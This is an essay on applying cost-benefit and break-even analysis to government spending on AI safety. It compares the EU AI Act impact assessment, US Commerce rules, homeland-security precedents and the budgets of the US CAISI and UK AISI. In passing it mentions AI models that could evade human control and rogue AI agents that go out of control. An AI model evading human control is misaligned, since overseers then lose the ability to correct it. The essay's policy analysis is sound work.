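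Some decision rules, such as minimax regret, need no probabilities. Minimax regret picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest, so its result can depend on which scenarios the analyst includes. Refusing the programme could forgo $24 billion and funding it could waste $8.5 billion, so the rule favours funding. But if the analyst adds a scenario in which the programme speeds up dangerous AI and raises the risk by as much as the optimistic scenario lowers it, funding could lose $44 billion and the rule favours refusal.

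### Who picks the inputs?

Heinzerling and Ackerman conclude that cost-benefit analysis is "neither objective nor transparent". When the EPA analysed arsenic in drinking water, it had no value for nonfatal bladder cancer, so it used a value for chronic bronchitis. They also examine a widely cited study that put the cost of some regulations at up to $99 billion per year of life saved. Advocates of cost-benefit analysis used the study's data to argue that better choices could save 60,000 more lives a year. But the government had never proposed any of the pollution controls in the part of the study that Heinzerling and Ackerman reproduce.

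Ackerman and Heinzerling observed in *Choice Cuts*, part of a magazine debate, that the George W. Bush administration was both the most hostile to environmental protection in recent memory and the most enthusiastic about cost-benefit analysis. A defender of the method argued that it makes people with other agendas "place their cards on the table".

Both sides are partly right. Officials can quote a ratio of 20 to support funding AI safety, or use Jones's curve to oppose it. But because Jones published his equations, readers can find and correct the mismatch of units, which they couldn't do with a minister's unexplained judgement. Refusing to calculate can also favour one side, as happened when the EPA stopped valuing cleaner air in dollars.

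Shulman and Thornley are open about wanting to reduce existential risk for reasons beyond the cost-benefit calculation. To guard against bias, a government could have outsiders set the assumed reduction in risk before anyone calculates the resulting benefit-cost ratio.

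## Has any government applied the method to AI?

The European Commission and the US Commerce Department have both published analyses of rules for advanced AI. Each estimated what its rules would cost companies, but neither put a money value on the deaths those rules might prevent. The closest precedent comes from US homeland security. Officials there didn't know the chance of a terrorist attack, so they worked out how much terrorism a rule would have to prevent for its benefits to equal its costs.

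### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it considers high-risk, such as software that controls critical utilities. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), complying would cost businesses and public authorities €100 million to €500 million in total by 2025. Verifying compliance could cost another 2% to 5% of investment in high-risk AI. The Commission did not quantify the benefits, but said that citizens would face less risk to their safety and rights and that companies would know what the law required.

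The European Commission's full *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimates that a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of extra work to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for an official check. In the safety chapter, the Commission wrote that every option aimed to reduce the risk of death, injury and damage from AI built into products, but it didn't estimate the number of deaths.

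The Commission scored each option from 0 (no better than existing law) to three plus signs. One criterion was efficiency, defined as the option's cost-benefit ratio. But the Commission had estimated only the costs in euros, so it couldn't calculate that ratio.

The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act could have included a break-even analysis. If preventing a death is valued at an illustrative €5 million, the Act would need to prevent 100 deaths to justify the highest cost estimate, €500 million. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the EU's 450 million people, lowering its probability by 1 in 450,000 would be enough. But the Commission was mainly concerned with unsafe products and violations of rights. The European Parliament and member states added the rules for the most capable general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the assessment didn't cover the part of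 the Act most relevant to catastrophe.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, along with other digital laws. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the whole package will save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had taken effect and postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement saves companies money but also delays any protection the requirements offer, and the 2021 assessment gave no monetary value for that protection to weigh against the savings.

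The UK government's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for Artificial Intelligence Governance* notes that most studies of AI regulation concentrate on compliance costs, and that the study behind the EU's assessment calculated only those costs. The effects that the UK document lists as missing concern markets, such as the burden on small firms, higher prices and consumers' trust, and do not include deaths.

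### American rules

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training, or planning to train, an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would also have to answer questions about their safety tests and security. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), lists models that could help non-experts make biological weapons or evade human control. It also warns that unreliable AI in military products could cause accidents with "injury or even loss of life". The department estimated that the rule would apply to at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, but it did not estimate the value of avoiding these harms.

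At $100 an hour, those 5,000 hours would cost $500,000 a year. With a VSL of $14.2 million, the rule would break even if it prevented one death every 28 years, or if it lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 189 million Americans by about 1 in 5 billion. That is an extremely low requirement, but reports prevent deaths only if officials act on them, and the $500,000 doesn't include the cost of acting.

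The department classed the rule as "significant" under Executive Order 12866. That label alone doesn't trigger a full cost-benefit analysis, and a rule below the order's cost threshold may not need one even if it concerns an enormous danger. In January 2025, before the rule became final, President Trump revoked the separate executive order behind the proposal.

The same month, the department issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips and of the files that make up some advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* justifies the controls on national security and foreign policy grounds. The bureau later said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

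State legislatures' fiscal analyses usually estimate only what a bill would cost the state, for example to hire staff, so analysts have no reason to count deaths prevented. Some of the laws do mention deaths. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, covers risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the two thresholds are equally bad, each death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in damage. But the legislature was deciding which risks companies must manage, so this figure is at most a hint of how it values a life.

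### How much terrorism must a rule prevent?

RAND's study of the rule on travel documents at US land borders shows how the homeland security method works. The researchers used an insurance-industry model to estimate the average yearly loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. They calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented 13% of the loss at the lower estimate or 7% at the higher one. Both figures imply that the rule cost around $360 million a year. If the true risk were half the model's estimate, the rule would have to prevent 14% to 26% of the loss.

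At $360 million a year, the travel rule would break even by preventing one attack like the London bombings of 2005 every 14 years, or one like the attacks of 11 September 2001 every 550 years. These intervals assume losses of about $5 billion for London and $200 billion for 11 September, the figures used in *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011).

The Department of Homeland Security also commissioned a study of the value of a statistical life by Lisa Robinson and colleagues, which recommended about $7 million per death in 2013 dollars. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) reports that the study also suggested the value might be doubled for dangers people dread and can't control. An AI catastrophe would probably qualify for the higher figure.

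For AI, officials could copy the break-even calculation but not RAND's starting point, because no comparable model of AI catastrophe exists.

### What Mueller and Stewart object to

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, think homeland security officials focus far too much on how bad an attack would be and too little on how likely it is. In 2008, for example, a rail company complained that the Transportation Security Administration, in its rule on railway security, had considered the consequences of an attack but not its probability. Asked in another submission what share of the total risk the rule would remove, the agency replied that it hadn't tried to quantify this because "risk is dynamic". After an extensive search of the Department of Homeland Security's publications, Mueller and Stewart found only one numerical estimate of risk reduction and no estimate of the likelihood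 of an attack.

Airport body scanners led to a similar dispute. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller estimated that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014. After a court ordered TSA to seek public comment on the scanners, researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center objected that the agency's analysis contained neither an estimate of benefits nor a break-even calculation. If preventing deaths is the only benefit counted, and each death is valued at $7 million, the scanners would have to save about 171 people a year to break even, roughly the number on one airliner. At $14 million per death, they would have to save about 86. Counting the aircraft and the wider economic damage would lower both numbers.

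TSA had analysed how much the scanners reduced risk, but it classified the results. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, called the secrecy unjustified. The Cato Institute, for which they wrote, argued that an agency can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details or intelligence about threats. The final rule, TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), took effect in May 2016. The classified study, TSA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), became public only in April 2024, after an appeal, which was too late for the public to use it in comments on the rule.

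Mueller and Stewart also apply break-even analysis to the $75 billion by which yearly homeland security spending had grown since 2001. The formula is:

attacks needed per year = cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

If the extra spending removes 75% of the risk, it breaks even only if the country would otherwise suffer 20 attacks a year like London's, or one like 11 September every two years. If it removes 45%, it breaks even only if the country would otherwise suffer 33 attacks a year like London's. They find such numbers implausible and conclude that most of the extra money was wasted.

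A defender of the spending can reply that attacks are rare because the spending works. Mueller and Stewart doubt this, and they think anyone who expects terrorists to become much more destructive has to explain why. By the same standard, advocates of AI safety spending would have the burden of proof, because they expect a sharp break with the past. They can at least point to a reason for expecting one, since AI systems are becoming more capable, whereas Mueller and Stewart saw little sign that terrorists were.

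### The 2022 Act and RAND's assessment

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency management agency, FEMA, to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The assessment had to cover the likelihood and consequences of the main threats, where experts could credibly estimate them.

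RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covers six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND describes AI largely as something that could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. The assessment compares the dangers, but it isn't a cost-benefit analysis because it doesn't weigh the cost of an AI safety programme against the deaths the programme would prevent.

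An analyst applying cost-benefit analysis to AI would have to decide how much of each danger to attribute to AI. If an AI system helps someone design a virus, for example, better vaccines and better safeguards on the system could each prevent the same deaths.

### Why agencies don't do it

National security is a weaker legal excuse for skipping cost-benefit analysis than it appears. Executive Order 12866 exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, but the exemption doesn't cover exports of non-defence goods, which include most AI chips. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. If a government test shows that a model can help make a weapon, officials have good reason to hide the details, but then outsiders can't check how much risk the test removed. The scanner case suggests that governments could compromise by publishing the cost and the break-even figure and keeping the rest classified.

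The rules described earlier create other obstacles. Congress can fund AI safety research without a cost-benefit analysis, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4 excludes deaths abroad, about 96% of the total in a worldwide catastrophe, from an agency's main estimate. Some reformers want fewer analyses, though not because of AI. The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* announces a proposal, due in October 2026, to stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for rules on taxes and on benefits such as Social Security.

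Agencies also object to the effort that analysis takes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked Homeland Security for a full analysis of scanning every US-bound shipping container. The department agreed that this would inform Congress but said it would place "significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could finish it within a year. Such a study would cost a trivial amount compared with a $10 billion AI programme.

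But more analysis wouldn't settle the probability of an AI catastrophe. The National Research Council committee that criticised Homeland Security's methods in 2010 also found that staff put too much effort into quantification and trusted very uncertain numbers. The committee exempted natural disasters from this criticism, where the department had extensive data.

Without such data, the choice of forecast can determine whether the risk from AI looks large enough to regulate. Mueller and Stewart report that regulators in several countries generally treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. In a review of 132 US decisions on cancer-causing substances, agencies never regulated a risk below 1 in 700,000. If Ord's 10% risk from AI is spread evenly over the century and a catastrophe kills five people in nine, each person's risk is about 1 in 1,700 a year, nearly six times the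 unacceptable level. If the superforecasters of 2022 were right about the period to 2030 and a catastrophe kills one person in ten, the risk is about 1 in 800,000 a year, lower than any risk regulated in that review. An official writing the analysis would have to choose between these forecasts and defend the choice, possibly in court. It is easier to describe the benefits in words or to call them too uncertain to price, as the EPA did with the benefits of cleaner air in 2026.

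## How far are current budgets from the justified amounts?

In fiscal 2026, which ended in September, the US government gave $10 million to its main office for testing advanced AI. Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP in most cases, which would be about $310 billion a year, or 31,000 times the office's budget. The AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 100 times the office's budget. The superforecasters' estimates from 2022 can justify spending anywhere from a quarter of that budget to 30 times the full amount.

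### Public budgets in late 2026

The office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2026 budget for NIST's work on AI research and measurement is $55 million, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for a larger budget. CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

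*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million and reports the administration's request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. That fiscal year began in October, but Congress has not settled the budget for it. The government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). A House bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its Republican supporters hope to pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

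Britain spends several times as much as the United States. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned £66 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, to maintain the institute's current operations. In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Budget that followed included £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

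| Programme | Amount | Period | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Testing advanced models, standards |
| US NIST, all AI work | $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | AI research and measurement, including CAISI |
| US CAISI, administration's request | $28 million | Fiscal 2027, not enacted | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats; study of Chinese models; promotion of American AI |
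| US CAISI, House bill | $100 million a year | 2027–2029, not passed | Testing, safety rules, monitoring the industry |
| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Research and testing |
| UK AISI | £60 million a year | 2026/27–2029/30 | Current operations |
| UK AISI, new money | £120 million | Not stated | Testing, research, technical standards |
| UK AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Not stated | Detecting biological threats, medical countermeasures |
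| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Not stated | Investigating and responding to rogue AI agents |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £220 million | 2026/27 | Research in many fields, including AI safety |

Only a small part of ARIA's budget goes to AI safety. Its main safety programme, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 with £59 million to spend over several years. AISI also gives grants to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend, began in 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities.

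The EU has an AI Office, and Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have institutes of their own. Canada's started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, about a tenth of AISI's budget. Even if each of these five bodies spent as much as AISI, their combined spending with AISI and CAISI would be about $490 million a year. Jones's figure for the United States alone would still be more than 600 times as large.

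The US government announced new AI measures in autumn 2026, but CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November. President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on AI's risks, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His administration also renamed CAISI, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

### What counts as safety?

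Much of the money in the table has more than one purpose. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million of new money for AI security. Only £120 million of that is for AISI. The rest includes £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend computer networks, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in those networks, and the biosecurity initiative. The biosecurity money would also help against natural pandemics, so counting all of it as AI safety spending would overstate how much Britain spends on AI safety.

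CAISI also has a mixed role. Gates and Szakal's slides say the larger budget would speed up AI innovation and help American companies dominate foreign competitors, before they mention testing for dangerous capabilities. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund gives grants of up to £200,000 for research on preventing misuse, but Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that the fund is also meant to raise public confidence so that more organisations adopt AI.

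Budget figures can also be confusing because they cover different periods. AISI's £240 million settlement covers four years, so it provides £60 million a year, less than the £66 million budget for 2025/26. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the extra £120 million. Spread over the same four years, it would raise AISI's budget to £90 million a year. If AISI had to spend it within two years, its budget would double to £120 million a year and then fall back to £60 million.

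Adding up programme budgets can also count the same money twice. ARIA and Canada's institute contributed to the Alignment Project, so their grants may appear in their own budgets and again in the project's total. The biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Those credits are not public spending and may cost the companies much less than their stated value.

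Intelligence and defence agencies also study dangerous uses of AI, but outsiders can't see how much they spend. If American agencies secretly spent $100 million a year, Jones's figure would be about 2,800 times total US spending instead of 31,000 times. Estimates differ even for public institutes. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while Associated Press puts it at about eight times. The second ratio fits the official figures better, since AISI's £60 million was worth about $80 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

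### The gap by three yardsticks

The table below compares the yardsticks with three possible US budgets: CAISI's current $10 million, the $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, and the $100 million a year in the House bill. A ratio below 1 means the budget is larger than the yardstick.

| Yardstick | Amount a year | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio to $55 million | Ratio to $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
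| Jones, 1% of GDP | $310 billion | 31,000 | 5,600 | 3,100 |
| Shulman and Thornley, AI measures | $1 billion | 100 | 18 | 10 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2050 | $300 million | 30 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2030 | $25 million | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Superforecasters, extinction by 2030 | $2.5 million | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Jones's 1% is the least secure of these estimates. It assumes that the risk over the decade averages 1% and that spending a year's GDP would remove about a quarter of that risk. With the units corrected, even $10 million would be too much to spend in his central case.

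Shulman and Thornley's figure is a cost estimate that spreads their $10 billion ceiling over a decade. The best budget could be half that figure or ten times as much, so spending that amount might still leave worthwhile projects unfunded.

The superforecasters' amounts are for removing 1% of the risk, assuming a VSL of $7 million, a 3% discount rate and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population. To pay for itself, CAISI's $10 million a year would need to remove about 0.4% of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030, or about 0.03% of the risk by 2050. The tournament's domain experts give much larger amounts for a 1% cut, roughly $0.9 billion a year by 2030 and $2.1 billion a year by 2050, close to what Shulman and Thornley's AI measures would cost.

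The size of the gap depends far more on the benchmark for justified spending than on how current spending is counted. The justified amount in the top row of the table is more than 100,000 times the amount in the bottom row, while counting all of NIST's AI work instead of only CAISI reduces the gap by a factor of 5.5. For Britain, 1% of GDP is around £30 billion, about 500 times AISI's yearly budget before the new funding.

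Private and philanthropic money narrows the gap only slightly. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), cites an estimate that the world spent just over $100 million on AI safety in 2024. According to the post, Jones's results imply a US budget 3,000 to 15,000 times as large. The upper figure should be about 23,000, based on 8% of GDP and the post's own value for 1%. The $100 million must leave out a good deal, because a year later AISI alone had a budget worth nearly $90 million. AI companies pay for safety research too, but much of that work also makes their products more reliable, so even full accounts would not show exactly how much they spend on safety. In 2020, safety spending was tiny compared with the billions spent on making AI more capable, according to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*.

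### Why the budgets are small

Countries may be free-riding by leaving the cost to each other, as Chevalier warned. But the United States has the most to gain, so it should be the least likely to free-ride, and it spends much less than Britain. AISI's budget is about $1.17 per person in Britain, while CAISI's is 3 cents per American.

If Britain and the United States alone split the cost of a $1 billion yearly programme in proportion to what each would gain by Shulman and Thornley's method, Britain would pay between $65 million and $180 million, depending on the British VSL used, and the United States would pay at least $820 million. AISI's $80 million is already within Britain's range. Some free-riding probably occurs, since Transformer reports that the published safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But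 free-riding can't explain why a country would refuse to pay for measures that benefit it even if nobody else contributes, which is how Shulman and Thornley describe their package.

Recruitment limits how fast budgets can grow. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. At $500,000 per researcher, as in the earlier example, $10 million pays for 20 people. Jones's 1% of GDP, or $310 billion, would pay for 620,000, far more than anyone could find. Hiring difficulties are a good reason not to spend that much next year, but they don't explain a $10 million budget well, because AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

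The government has also caused some of the difficulty itself. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic. His replacement left within months.

Officials may think a catastrophe is unlikely. If each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, as in Jones's rough calculation, $10 million a year is the best US budget when the risk of extinction over the decade is about 1 in 330,000. That risk is three times the superforecasters' estimate for the years to 2030, so a reasonable person could hold a view of the risk that justifies the present budget. The administration's other actions in 2026 suggest more concern, since it put export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed one of OpenAI's. But officials may have been worried about cyberattacks, which they could fear while dismissing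 the chance of mass deaths.

Spending plans show priorities more clearly. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is about 1,600 times the amount requested for CAISI. The gap is much smaller in Britain, where the main research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is almost seven times AISI's original settlement of £240 million for the same period. The settlement is also 12% of the £2 billion that Britain set aside for its AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

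The United States could easily afford more. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion for the departments and agencies covered by the bill that funds NIST, and the $28 million requested for CAISI is about 0.035% of that. But CAISI has to compete with NIST's other work for money. The administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million, so more money for AI testing means deeper cuts elsewhere in the agency.

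A government may also expect AI developers to pay for prevention. They create the danger and can test their systems before anyone else has access, and the Associated Press describes the American industry as largely trusted to regulate itself. If developers did all the necessary work, a small public budget would be enough, but they would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe, so they may spend too little on preventing one. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

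Regulation can also take the place of public spending. Democrats and Republicans both support bills that would require developers of the most advanced AI to follow a plan for managing its risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Companies would pay most of the cost of such a law instead of the federal government. But these bills are still proposals, so they can't explain why CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million for three years, and Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make their prospects uncertain. A strict law would probably also raise public spending, because the regulator would need staff who can judge the quality of companies' tests. The House bill would combine regulation with spending by having CAISI develop safety rules and giving it $100 million a year.

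The American budget seems to reflect priorities more than any economic obstacle. Free-riding and recruitment problems could each explain a budget somewhat below the best one, but Britain faces both, has less to gain, and still spends eight times as much as the United States.

### Whether to spend the next dollar

Congress has to decide whether to add $17 million to CAISI's budget, as the administration has asked. The gap between the current $10 million and the $310 billion (1% of GDP) that Jones recommends is little help in judging what that money would achieve. The recommendation makes the present budget look thousands of times too small, yet a legislator who accepted Jones's central case, with the units corrected, should reject the $17 million.

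With a VSL of $14.2 million and a 7% discount rate, one year's increase of $17 million would break even if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe in ten years by about 1 in 80 million. More testers could plausibly achieve that if someone acted on what they found. Nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Hiring more testers under those conditions might produce better reports without making anyone safer. Letting CAISI publish again would cost almost nothing and could make its existing $10 million more useful. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but its staff work closely with other British agencies and developers list its findings, so extra money may achieve more there than at CAISI.

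Money that passes a cost-benefit test can still do more good elsewhere. In a reply to Impatient_Longtermist's post, a commenter points out that charities recommended by GiveWell, which rates charities by the good they do per dollar, save a life in poor countries for about $5,000. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the package prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, the cost would fall to $16,000 per death prevented, still about three times the charities' cost. A US agency that counts only American deaths would not make this comparison, and the charities couldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars as effectively. They probably could spend an extra $17 million that well, though, so someone who counts all lives equally would need a reason to think that early AI safety money is much more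 effective than the package's average.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, has said that CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year. The bill provided $20 million a year when a House committee considered it. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need. Congress could deal with that uncertainty by raising the budget in steps, releasing each increase once CAISI had filled the posts it already had money for and could show which of its findings had led a developer to change a model.
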